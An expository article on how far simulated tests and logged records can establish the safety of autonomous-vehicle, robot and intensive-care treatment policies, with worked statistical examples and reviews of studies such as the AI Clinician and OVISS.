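Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one in 10,000 real trips, and the car under test crashes in one of every 100 dangerous cut-ins. Its true crash rate is then one per million trips. If the traffic model produces these cut-ins on only one in 100,000 trips, the simulated crash rate is one per 10 million trips.

Importance sampling reproduces this error exactly, because the weights correct only for the testers' changes to the simulated traffic, not for differences between the traffic model and real traffic. A test with about 100 crashes would give a rate of one in 10 million with a relative error of 10%. The true rate is 90 standard errors away, but nothing in the results would reveal this, and a longer test would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

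Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that its expected result matches that of ordinary driving in their traffic model. They add that the model represents real-world safety because it comes from recorded driving. That argument is weakest for rare behavior. Sarkar and Czarnecki note that the available recordings often contain only typical driving, and Liu and Feng warn that a small absolute error in the probability of a dangerous maneuver could be fatal.

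Simulation can still greatly reduce the real driving needed when the trigger is much more common than the crash. Estimating the frequency of these cut-ins to within 10% would take about a million recorded trips, compared with 100 million for the crashes. The simulator then only has to reproduce how the car responds to a cut-in. This advantage disappears if the trigger is itself a one-in-a-million event.

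### Calibration against recorded crashes

Defenders of simulated testing reply that they can calibrate the traffic against records of real crashes and near-misses. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which simulated drivers make mistakes, such as briefly ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles. The researchers run the simulation, compare the frequency of each type of crash with the records, and multiply the probability of each kind of mistake by a factor between 0.5 and 2 to reduce the difference. They assume that crashes rise in proportion to mistakes, which is only roughly true for small changes, so they repeat the process until the results settle.

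The calibrated simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records, and its mix of crash types was similar to Ann Arbor's. This rules out large errors in the overall crash rate of the simulated human drivers. But the researchers had tuned the simulation to match recorded crashes, so the agreement mostly shows that the tuning worked. A stronger test would compare the simulation's predictions for another city with crash records not used in the tuning.

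Even a perfect match with human crashes can hide a tenfold error in an automated car's rate, as these invented numbers show.

| | Real traffic | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-ins | 1 in 10,000 trips | 1 in 100,000 trips |
| Cut-ins in which a human driver crashes | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Human crash rate | 1 per million trips | 1 per million trips |
| Cut-ins in which the automated car crashes | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
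| Automated car's crash rate | 50 per million trips | 5 per million trips |

A simulator can reproduce the real crash rate even when its traffic and its human drivers are both unrealistic. Suppose cars cut in front of others a tenth as often in simulation as on real roads, but simulated drivers crash in one of every ten cut-ins and real drivers in one of every hundred. The two errors cancel for those drivers, but not when the simulator is used to test a different driver, such as a learned driving policy. Near-miss data would reveal the errors, because real drivers have 99 near-misses per crash and the simulated drivers have only nine. Calibration therefore needs near-miss records as well as crash reports, but companies rarely share the near-miss records.

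Recorded crashes can also improve simulated ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which finds real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers, from their first intentions through their emergency responses to the collision. This should make the simulated failures more realistic, but it doesn't provide a failure rate.

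Calibrating the traffic does not account for errors in perception. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware.Universe the exact positions of surrounding road users, so their crash rate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect them. They suggest adding simulated sensors and say learned video simulators may help, but acknowledge that reproducing human driving accurately over long periods remains difficult.

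Crash records from human traffic also can't show how people will treat a driverless car. If drivers learn that it always brakes for them, they may cut in front of it more often than they do with human drivers. Measuring how often this happens requires recordings of driverless cars in real traffic.

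## How well simulated results predict real ones

A more direct way to check a simulator is to run the same policy in it and on the real machine, then compare the results. Robot arms suit such tests because a failed attempt usually results in nothing worse than a dropped object.

### The robot-hand benchmark

In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) released matching datasets from a simulator and from real robots. At the time, research on offline reinforcement learning relied mostly on simulated data and tests. Their robot, TriFinger, has three finger-like arms with three joints each. In the Push task, it has to move a cube to within 2 cm of a target. In the Lift task, it has to pick the cube up and hold it at a target position, within 22 degrees of a target angle. A high barrier keeps the cube in the arena, so the robots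 can run unsupervised.

The researchers first trained expert policies by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator. They varied friction and other physical properties from run to run, so that the policies would cope with a real robot whose exact properties nobody knew. Results on the real robot still depended heavily on the random training seed, so they tested policies from 20 seeds on it and kept the best.

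They then ran the same policies, with the same code, in a second simulator and on six real robots. Each Push dataset has 3,840 runs of 15 seconds, or 16 hours of data, and each Lift dataset has 2,400 runs of 30 seconds, or 20 hours. Some datasets contain only expert runs, while others mix expert runs with those of a weaker policy or come from policies saved at various stages of training.

| Policies that produced the data | Success in simulation | Success on real robots |
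|---|---|---|
| Push, expert | 95% | 92% |
| Push, half expert and half weaker | 53% | 51% |
| Push, various stages of training | 76% | 49% |
| Lift, expert | 87% | 66% |
| Lift, half expert and half weaker | 50% | 40% |
| Lift, various stages of training | 68% | 42% |

The expert's failure rate rose from 5% to 8% on the easier task and from 13% to 34% on the harder one. The gap would probably be larger for a typical policy, since the researchers had picked the expert for its performance on real robots.

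Gürtler and colleagues next trained five offline algorithms on each dataset and tested each resulting policy on the system that had produced its training data. When trained on expert data, the best algorithm, CRR, pushed the cube with 94% success in simulation and 87% on the robots. Its success rates for lifting were 80% and 57%. Another algorithm, AWAC, succeeded in 55% of simulated lifts after training on the half-expert mixture, but in only 3% of real ones. CQL, by contrast, did better on the real Push task (54%) than on the simulated one (3%), so a developer who had screened algorithms in simulation would have discarded it.

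To find the cause, the researchers raised the noise in the simulator to as much as twice the level on the real robots. Performance fell only slowly, and the simulator already included sensing and action delays, so they concluded that the likely causes were the complicated contact between the soft fingertips and the cube, and the bending of the robot's parts.

Outside researchers could request access to the robots and submit a policy as Python code, which the cluster then ran. They could observe directly what a new policy did instead of estimating it from a log, but nobody could offer the same service for policies that treat intensive-care patients.

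### Measures of agreement

Researchers usually summarize such comparisons with one of three numbers. The success rates of the five algorithms on the expert Lift data show how these numbers differ. Each algorithm learned separately from the simulated and the real data, so each row compares results for the same algorithm, not the same policy. The three numbers are calculated the same way in either case.

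| Algorithm | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| CRR | 80% | 57% |
| AWAC | 75% | 24% |
| BC (plain imitation) | 64% | 27% |
| IQL | 47% | 29% |
| CQL | 0% | 0% |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. If $x_i$ is the simulated score of policy $i$, $y_i$ is its real score, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}} .$$

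A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, and 0 means no linear relation. Here $r$ is 0.83.

The Spearman rank correlation, $\rho$, applies the same formula to the policies' positions in the two rankings. With $N$ policies and no ties, it simplifies to

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two positions of policy $i$. AWAC falls from second place to fourth and IQL rises from fourth to second, so the sum is 8 and $\rho$ is 0.6.

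Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, takes account of how much a wrong ranking matters. Xuanlin Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with a simulator called SIMPLER. For each policy, the tester finds all the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real gap among them, and averages these gaps over all policies:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ |y_i-y_j|\cdot v_{ij},$$

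where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator and the real test order policies $i$ and $j$ differently, and 0 otherwise. The largest gap is 0.05 for AWAC and IQL, 0.03 for BC, and zero for the other two, which gives an MMRV of 0.026. This is low because the misordered algorithms performed about equally badly on the real robots. A developer who trusted the simulated order would lose at most five percentage points.

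All three numbers depend on which policies the tester includes. Without CQL, which failed completely in both versions, the Pearson correlation drops from 0.83 to 0.51 and the rank correlation from 0.6 to 0.2. A developer close to release has to choose between policies that all work fairly well, so a correlation that depends on a few very bad policies overstates how much the simulator will help.

### Tests of general-purpose robot policies

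Much recent work concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models, which produce a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. They learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. Comparing them takes many real trials, so in 2025 Pranav Atreya and colleagues set up RoboArena, which distributes the trials among laboratories that use the same design of robot arm. Simulator developers can compare their own results with the real ones on its public leaderboard.

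In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and tested policies on tasks such as picking up objects and opening drawers. For picking, they compared the policies' simulated scores with results from 752 real RoboArena trials and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing were also positive, but were based on fewer real trials and had wider error bars.

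The two picking scores measure slightly different things. The simulated robot succeeds if it lifts the object by one centimeter, while the RoboArena scores include partial credit. So the comparison is good evidence about which policies are better at picking, but it doesn't show that the simulated success rates are accurate.

Kim and colleagues also used the simulator to look for weaknesses. The success rate of π0.5, a leading policy, fell to 2% when they blocked the wrist camera and to 20% when they blocked the external camera. These are useful warnings that would have taken many trials to find on real robots. But the high correlation comes from trials with working cameras, so it doesn't confirm that a real robot would react the same way to a blocked camera.

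*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) reports much less consistent results. It compares five VLA policies in three simulators and on a real arm, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks as closely as they could, then changed one aspect at a time: the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object.

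| Rank correlation with real results | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed appearance | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Changed layout | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Changed wording | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.50 | Not available | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real results when the wording changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the appearance changed. A developer who checked it only on wording would have trusted it far too much. The average MMRV was 0.128 for SIMPLER, 0.060 for VLA-Arena and 0.030 for REALM.

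Each entry in the table is uncertain because it is based on few policies and few trials. Five policies ranked at random have about a 12% chance of a rank correlation of 0.7 or more. Each real score comes from about 45 trials, five on each task, so its standard error can be as much as seven percentage points. Chance in the real trials may therefore explain some of the agreement between simulated and real results, as well as some of the disagreement.

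The researchers also scored how much each change hurt the policies, from 0 for the least damaging to 1 for the most. These scores matter more for safety than the ranking does, because they show developers where to expect failures. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most damage, with a score of 1.00, followed by layout at 0.68. REALM's scores for both were close to the real ones. VLA-Arena rated layout as the most damaging change and gave unfamiliar objects only 0.30, which would have misled its users about the robot's main weakness.

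Agreement improved when the researchers briefly trained the policies on demonstrations from REALM before testing them there. The average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875, and the MMRV halved to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the pattern of weaknesses matched the real one less well than with no extra training, perhaps because the policies had overfitted to the simulator. The researchers found the best number using the same real results they used to measure agreement, so a fair test of the method would need new policies or new tasks. The extra training also changes the policy, so a tester who needs a safety claim about the original would have to show that the two versions fail in the same ways.

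### Simulators learned from video

Building a simulated kitchen takes a lot of work, and its physics may still be wrong. Some researchers instead train a neural network on recordings of robots. The network predicts the next video frame from the recent frames and the robot's next action. The policy uses this frame to choose another action, and the cycle repeats.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained such a simulator on recordings from the type of robot arm that RoboArena uses. Eight policies ran in the simulator, starting from the opening images of RoboArena trials, and produced 4,186 videos of up to 30 seconds. GPT-4o, a commercial AI model, scored each video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard. The evaluation took about 100 hours on one graphics processor.

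The simulator is least reliable when the robot touches something. The predicted scene is usually stable until then, but afterwards the object may disintegrate or become unrecognizable. A run scores 3 points out of 5 if the video breaks down at contact, so that the policy isn't blamed for the simulator's error. This is reasonable for ranking policies, and replacing the scores with a plain success rate lowered the rank correlation to 0.922. For a safety test, however, this rule removes the most important part of the run, since contact is when a robot crushes a cup or a finger.

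The automated scoring was also lenient. On about 100 videos that people scored too, GPT-4o's scores averaged about one point higher, and it sometimes marked a video as a success when nothing in the scene had moved. This leniency hardly affects the correlation if it is similar for every policy.

Jeon and colleagues then edited the opening images to look like places where large-scale tests would be impractical, including an operating room, a nuclear facility and a disaster site. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, so the new scenery barely changed the simulated ranking. But because the leaderboard comes from RoboArena's own settings, the correlation doesn't show that the ranking would hold for real robots in those places.

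A smaller version of the approach uses a separate simulator for each task. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) recorded about 600 runs per task, which took one person around six hours. They tested four kinds of imitation-trained policy, saved at different stages of training, from 20 starting positions on each of four tasks. Simulated and real scores had a strong positive correlation, but policies tended to score slightly higher in simulation on three of the tasks. The test conditions were favorable because the starting positions came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data.

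A learned simulator can predict events that aren't in its recordings, such as how a familiar mug will move from a new position. One that starts from a general video model, as RoboWorld does, may also have learned from other footage what breaking glass looks like, which could help it realistically depict an accident that no robot in the data has had. But it can't learn from such footage how hard a particular gripper has to squeeze to break the glass, or how often that happens.

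If a glass breaks in one grip out of 10,000, there is an 82% chance that recordings of 2,000 grips contain no breaks. A network trained on those recordings has no data from which to predict a break, however accurate it is on the other grips. If the recordings contain a single break, the apparent rate is one in 2,000, which is five times too high. More computing power doesn't solve this, because the recordings lack information about how often glasses really break.

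Video also leaves out some of the causes of what happens. Wang and colleagues train their simulators on the robot's actions and 128-by-128-pixel color images. These images can't show a hairline crack in a glass or the force on a rigid object that hardly deforms. Recordings of people controlling a robot also contain few dangerous actions, so a reckless policy would soon take the simulator beyond the situations in its training data. Recordings of staged accidents could supply some of the missing cases.

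### High correlation and safety

Even a perfect correlation can hide a large error in the failure rate, as this invented example shows.

| Policy | Failure rate in simulation | Real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1% |
| B | 0.2% | 2% |
| C | 0.3% | 3% |
| D | 0.4% | 4% |
| E | 0.5% | 5% |

The Pearson and rank correlations are both 1, and the MMRV is zero, but the simulator understates every policy's failure rate tenfold. If users can accept a failure rate of at most 0.5%, all five policies pass in simulation and none passes in reality. The Pearson correlation can't detect this error, because $r$ stays the same when one set of scores is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. An accurate ranking is enough to choose the best policy, but checking whether that policy meets a failure-rate limit requires an accurate estimate of the rate itself.

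Tests that pair simulated trials with real ones often include too few real trials to reveal the simulator's error. In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) build simulated rooms from panoramic photographs and report a strong correlation between simulated and real results for four policies, with 100 simulated trials and 20 real ones per configuration. Even if all 20 real trials succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 14%.

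Twenty real runs of each policy in the example would produce only about three failures in total. Policy A would have an 82% chance of no failures, a result that would seem to agree with its simulated failure rate of 0.1%.

Rare faults also have almost no effect on a correlation between success rates. If a policy injures someone in one run out of 1,000, its success rate falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the normal variation between tests. Even in 752 trials of that policy, there would be a 47% chance of seeing no injury.

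A more basic limitation is that these studies mostly score task success, not safety. A robot that picks up the right cup but knocks over another on the way can still get a full score. The simulated pick-and-place task of Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring harm, because the robot fails if it pushes the container more than 10 cm or turns it more than 45 degrees. But this rule is part of the success score, and their published correlations are for picking, opening and closing, not pick-and-place.

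The robot-hand data are better suited to this comparison because they include motor torques and fingertip forces. A researcher could assign a safety cost of 1 to every step with a force above some limit, then compare the total cost in simulation and on the real robots. This would be a demanding test of the simulator, since Gürtler and colleagues suspect that it models contact badly. Dropping the cube could also count as a safety cost. In the expert Lift data from the real robots, the cube reached its target at some point in 87% of runs but was there at the end in only 66%, so the robot failed to keep it there in at least 21%.

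How well simulated results predict real ones can also depend on how a policy was trained. Most of the policies in the 2026 studies imitate demonstrations, so they had little opportunity to exploit a simulator's mistakes. Reinforcement learning in a simulator rewards whatever works there, including behavior that is impossible in reality. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues compared nine navigation models in a real laboratory and a simulated copy made from a scan. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, largely because the simulated robots had learned to slide along walls after hitting them. Changing the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.84. A high correlation for imitation-trained policies is therefore weak evidence that the same simulator will predict real results for a policy that learned in it by trial and error.

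For safety, it is more useful to compare simulated and real failure rates directly, separately for each kind of harm. If a simulator predicts a failure rate of 0.1% and the true rate is 1%, a test of 300 real runs has an 80% chance of containing two or more failures. If the simulator were right, that chance would be only 4%. A test of this size is practical for a robot arm, and statistical methods can then use the real runs to correct the simulated estimate. But if the true failure rate were one in a million, detecting the same tenfold error would take about three million real runs.

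## Judging a new policy from records made under an old one

A robotics laboratory can check a simulator with a few hundred real runs, but a hospital can't try an untested dosing policy on a few hundred patients, because the policy might kill some of them. Researchers can instead use the hospital's records of thousands of past patients to estimate how a different policy would have done. To do this, they extend the importance weight for a single decision to a whole stay in intensive care.

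### Weights over many decisions

Over a stay with $H$ decisions, the ratios for the single decisions multiply:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_e$ is the target policy and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy. The probabilities of the patient's responses cancel, as they do for a single decision. Averaging $w$ times the total reward over all patients gives an estimate of the target policy's expected reward, and using the total safety cost instead gives its expected cost.

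Many learned policies are deterministic, meaning they always choose the same action in the same state. The numerator of each ratio is 1 if the doctors did what the policy would have done and 0 if they didn't. A single dose that differs from the policy's choice therefore gives the whole stay a weight of zero.

Suppose a fixed new policy agrees with clinicians on 70% of decisions, independently each time, and every patient has 13 decisions. The share of records that match throughout is $0.7^{13}$, or about 1%, so about 37 records in a log of 3,855 patients are usable. With 20 decisions per patient, about three are usable. With 90% agreement and 13 decisions, about 980 are.

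The effective sample size is the amount of data that still informs the estimate. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the number of patients with a non-zero weight. A stricter definition, common in statistics, is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. The two agree when all the non-zero weights are equal. If one of 25 patients has half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the simple count is 25, but the stricter measure is about four.

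### Estimators and their trade-offs

Ordinary importance sampling is unbiased if the weights are correct, but it can give estimates outside the range of possible scores. Suppose survival scores 100, death scores −100, and each matching patient in a log of 1,000 has a weight of 100. About ten patients should match, but if 15 match and all of them survive, the estimate is 150, which is above the maximum possible score of 100.

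Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients, which brings that estimate back to 100. The result always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes, so its variance is much lower. The method adds some bias, which shrinks as the number of matching patients grows. If only one patient matches, for example, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

A reward can't depend on later actions, so per-decision importance sampling weights the reward at the third decision, for example, by only the first three ratios. This helps with insulin dosing, where every glucose reading can produce a reward, but not when the only reward depends on whether the patient survives the stay.

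A model-based estimator uses the log to predict how patients in each state respond to each dose, then calculates the target policy's results from those predictions. It can combine the first hours of one patient's stay with the later hours of another's, so it discards far less data and has low variance. But if the model is wrong, more data of the same kind won't remove the bias. Related methods predict the total future reward directly and have much the same problem.

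Doubly robust estimators start from a prediction and use the weights to correct its errors. For a single decision the formula is

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat q(s_i,\pi_e)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat q(s_i,a_i)$ is the predicted reward for the recorded action, and $\hat q(s_i,\pi_e)$ is the predicted reward averaged over the target policy's actions. The corrections average to zero if the predictions are right, and they remove the prediction error on average if the weights are right.

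| Estimator | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | None if the weights are correct | Very high for long stays |
| Weighted importance sampling | Some, but it shrinks with more matching patients | Lower |
| Per-decision importance sampling | As for the ordinary or weighted version | Lower if rewards arrive throughout the stay |
| Model-based | Can be large and permanent | Low |
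| Doubly robust | Small if either the predictions or the weights are accurate | Usually lower than with weights alone |

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) describes a doubly robust estimator for long sequences that avoids the product of ratios. It weights the data by comparing how often the two policies reach a given state and take a given action there. The amount of usable data then need not shrink exponentially with the length of the stay, but only if the recorded state contains everything about the past that affects the future. An analyst who doubts that it does has to match whole histories and accept the loss of data.

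Most of these methods also need many separate trajectories. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that can work with a few very long trajectories if only a few of the recorded variables matter. It is therefore better suited to machines that run for years than to intensive care patients, who may stay only two days.

### The AI Clinician

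In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes it as a proof of concept from Imperial College London. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from 17,083 patients in the third version of the MIMIC database. The system divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. In each block, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

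The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* summarizes the main evidence for the system: patients survived most often when their doses were closest to the suggested ones, and did worse as the difference grew.

Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski, examined this kind of evidence in the same year. They learned their own policy, similar to the AI Clinician's, from 19,275 sepsis patients in the same database, using four-hour blocks, 750 states and 25 possible combinations of doses. The policy earned 100 points at the end of a stay if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died, with no reward before then. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and testing it on the rest.

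### How 3,855 patients became 25

Each test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 blocks (about 15 hours), compared with 13 blocks (52 hours) for patients in general.

Both results follow from multiplying the ratios. At 70% agreement, a three-block stay has a 34% chance of matching the policy throughout, and a 13-block stay has 1%. The few long stays that match get larger weights, which in theory make up for those that don't. But a sample of 25 may contain hardly any long stays, and weighting can't correct for patients missing from the sample.

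The policy's disagreement with doctors explains only part of the loss. Gottesman and colleagues also tested a fixed policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state. Doctors often treat patients in the same recorded state differently, so this policy matched just 167 patients, whose stays averaged six blocks.

About 21% of the patients died. Even if all 25 patients had equal weights, an estimated death rate near 21% would have a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the test could hardly distinguish a policy that halved mortality from one that left it unchanged.

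The estimators also disagreed. The unweighted ones gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The model-based one gave the learned policy a value of about 70. The researchers discounted later rewards, so the doctors' results correspond to a value of about 30, and zero deaths would correspond to about 50. A value of 70 would therefore mean that nobody died and patients also left in about half the usual time. A weighted doubly robust estimator still gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors, but it relied partly on the same optimistic model. The advantage disappeared with a weighted per-decision estimator, which uses no model.

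Even the policy under test depended on arbitrary choices. In a separate experiment, the researchers grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points. The resulting policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

### Why never treating came first

The weighted per-decision estimator also ranked a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors above all the others, including the doctors' own. Only patients who had received neither treatment during their whole stay matched this policy, and they had been less ill to begin with.

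An invented log of 1,000 patients shows how records made under an old policy can mislead. Of 900 mild cases, doctors leave 300 untreated, and 3% of mild patients die with or without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 severe cases, and 60% of those patients die. The log has 87 deaths, a rate of 8.7%. A new policy of never treating anyone matches only the 300 untreated patients, nine of whom die, a rate of 3%. Withholding treatment therefore seems to prevent about two thirds of deaths, but the 3% rate excludes severe cases because doctors treated all of them.

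Weighting can make untreated severe patients count more only if the log contains some. This log has none. Each untreated mild patient has a weight of 3, so the weights total 900 instead of the expected 1,000, and the missing 100 correspond to the severe cases. An analyst can look for such a shortfall, but in a real log with long stays, random variation in the weights can hide it.

Like Riachi and colleagues, Gottesman and colleagues saw learned policies undertreat the sickest patients, and the same gap explains why. Gottesman and colleagues also tested a policy that could decide only when to put patients on a breathing tube, and it did so noticeably more often than doctors did. The tube was its only way to help a very ill patient, and the overuse disappeared once the policy could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

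### The U-shaped plot

The evidence for the AI Clinician came from comparing mortality with the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy suggested. Researchers often plot this comparison as a graph. If the curve is U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the difference is zero, it seems to show that patients do best when doctors follow the policy.

Gottesman and colleagues got this U shape for their learned policy. They got similar shapes for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and for vasopressors the results for all three policies were indistinguishable.

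For a policy of never treating, the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received is the dose received. The sickest patients get the largest doses, so mortality rises with this difference even if the drug helps.

The other policies produced almost the same curve because of how the researchers grouped doses. One group was no treatment, and each of the other four held a quarter of the doses doctors had given. Most doses were small and a few were very large. If the typical doses in the five groups were, for example, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 40 units, any suggestion below the top group would be within four units of no treatment. On a graph that extends to 40 units, a random policy would usually look much like one that never treats.

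Equal-sized dose ranges would avoid the second problem but leave very few patients in the higher ranges. Sicker patients would also still get more treatment. A U-shaped plot is therefore weak evidence that the AI Clinician's doses would save lives.

### Unrecorded confounders

Even with plenty of matching patients, the estimates are reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm this, so analysts have to ask clinicians what they consider when choosing a treatment.

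In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021), learned policies for treating sepsis consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours of life. The data did not record, among other things, that some families had decided to stop extraordinary measures after talking with the doctor. In such data, stopping the drug can seem to cause the death, even though the doctors stopped it because they expected the patient to die.

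If analysts can't rule out a confounder, they can calculate how much damage one of a given strength could do. In the approach of Bennett and colleagues, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability in the log that state $s'$ follows action $a$ in state $s$. The true probability $U$ may differ from it by at most a factor of $\Lambda$ in either direction:

$$\frac1\Lambda\ \le\ \frac{U(s'\mid s,a)}{P(s'\mid s,a)}\ \le\ \Lambda .$$

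A $\Lambda$ of 1 means no hidden confounding. For any larger value, the method finds the best and worst results compatible with the data.

Suppose we infer from the log that 1% of patients would die in each of 13 blocks under the target policy. The table shows the range of mortality over the whole stay.

| $\Lambda$ | Lowest mortality | Highest mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 1.2 | 10.3% | 14.5% |
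| 1.5 | 8.3% | 17.8% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 23.1% |

If 14% of similar patients die under the doctors' policy, the target policy looks better. But a confounder that changed each block's death rate by a fifth would be enough to reverse the comparison.

Bennett and colleagues' bounds are the tightest possible for a given $\Lambda$. Their method provides confidence intervals for the bounds, so it accounts for the limited number of patients as well as confounding. If the analyst estimates some of the quantities used to compute the bounds badly, the bounds may be wider than necessary but are still valid.

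The weak point is the choice of $\Lambda$, because no one can estimate the strength of an unrecorded factor from the data. The method also assumes that hidden factors arise independently at each decision, but a patient's frailty or a family's wishes can last for the whole stay. Bennett and colleagues cite research in which lasting confounders changed the estimated value by an amount that grew exponentially with the number of decisions.

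Researchers can also try to recover the missing information from indirect measurements. Bennett and Kallus (2021), in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, use two kinds of proxy for a hidden confounder: one with no direct effect on the outcome and another with no direct effect on the treatment. With suitable proxies, the method can estimate a policy's value despite the confounder. They tested it in a sepsis simulator, where they knew the hidden confounder. Anyone applying the method in a hospital would have to argue that the proxies are suitable.

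Automated systems that log their action probabilities have an advantage in off-policy evaluation. Bennett and Kallus cite a result by Chandak and colleagues that such evaluation can work under very general confounding if those probabilities are known.

### Better intervals

Since 2018, researchers have paid more attention to how uncertain these estimates are. In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the log to build a model of how the environment responds to each action. They use that model to generate many artificial logs of the same size under the behaviour policy, and calculate the target policy's value from each. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. Unlike the usual method, which resamples complete trajectories, this one can also use fragments of them.

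In a small test problem with two states and ten decisions, a 95% interval computed from 100 trajectories had an average width of 1.36, compared with 1.53 for resampling whole trajectories. The intervals contained the true value in 93% and 92% of tests, respectively, slightly below the intended 95%.

The new method did worse on a harder problem, in which the target policy has to walk along the edge of a cliff. With 50 trajectories, its 95% interval contained the true value in only 72% of tests. The older method reached 93%, but only because its intervals averaged 944 points wide, in a task where the penalty for falling off the cliff is 50. With 500 trajectories, the new method reached 95% with an average width of 3.5.

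These are toy problems with few states, and the theory still assumes full coverage. For a log like the one that left 25 usable patients, newer methods can describe the uncertainty more accurately, but they can't supply the missing evidence.

In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the theory, Steier (2025) notes that published guarantees require more data as coverage gets worse. Steier advises developers with poor coverage to report an interval and postpone deployment until they can collect more data.

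### The OVISS study of vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) describes OVISS, the most ambitious recent attempt to judge a treatment policy from records. Patients in septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. The policy decides each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. This is a much simpler choice than the AI Clinician's, which is among 25 combinations of doses.

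Kalimouttou and colleagues learned the policy from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals, whose records came from MIMIC, eICU and a Pennsylvania hospital network. The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of the external patients, compared with the 31% who received it. It would also have started the drug at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas doctors started it at a median of 0.37.

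Under weighted importance sampling, the policy's estimated expected reward was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. The reward combines survival, blood pressure, organ function and other outcomes, so the points can't be read as lives saved. For the 628 internal test patients alone, the interval ran from −48 to 129, so harm can't be ruled out.

A separate analysis compared hours in which doctors' decisions matched the policy with hours in which they didn't, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Matching the policy was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the external patients died. If the association were causal, matching the policy would reduce a 41% risk of death to roughly 35 or 36%.

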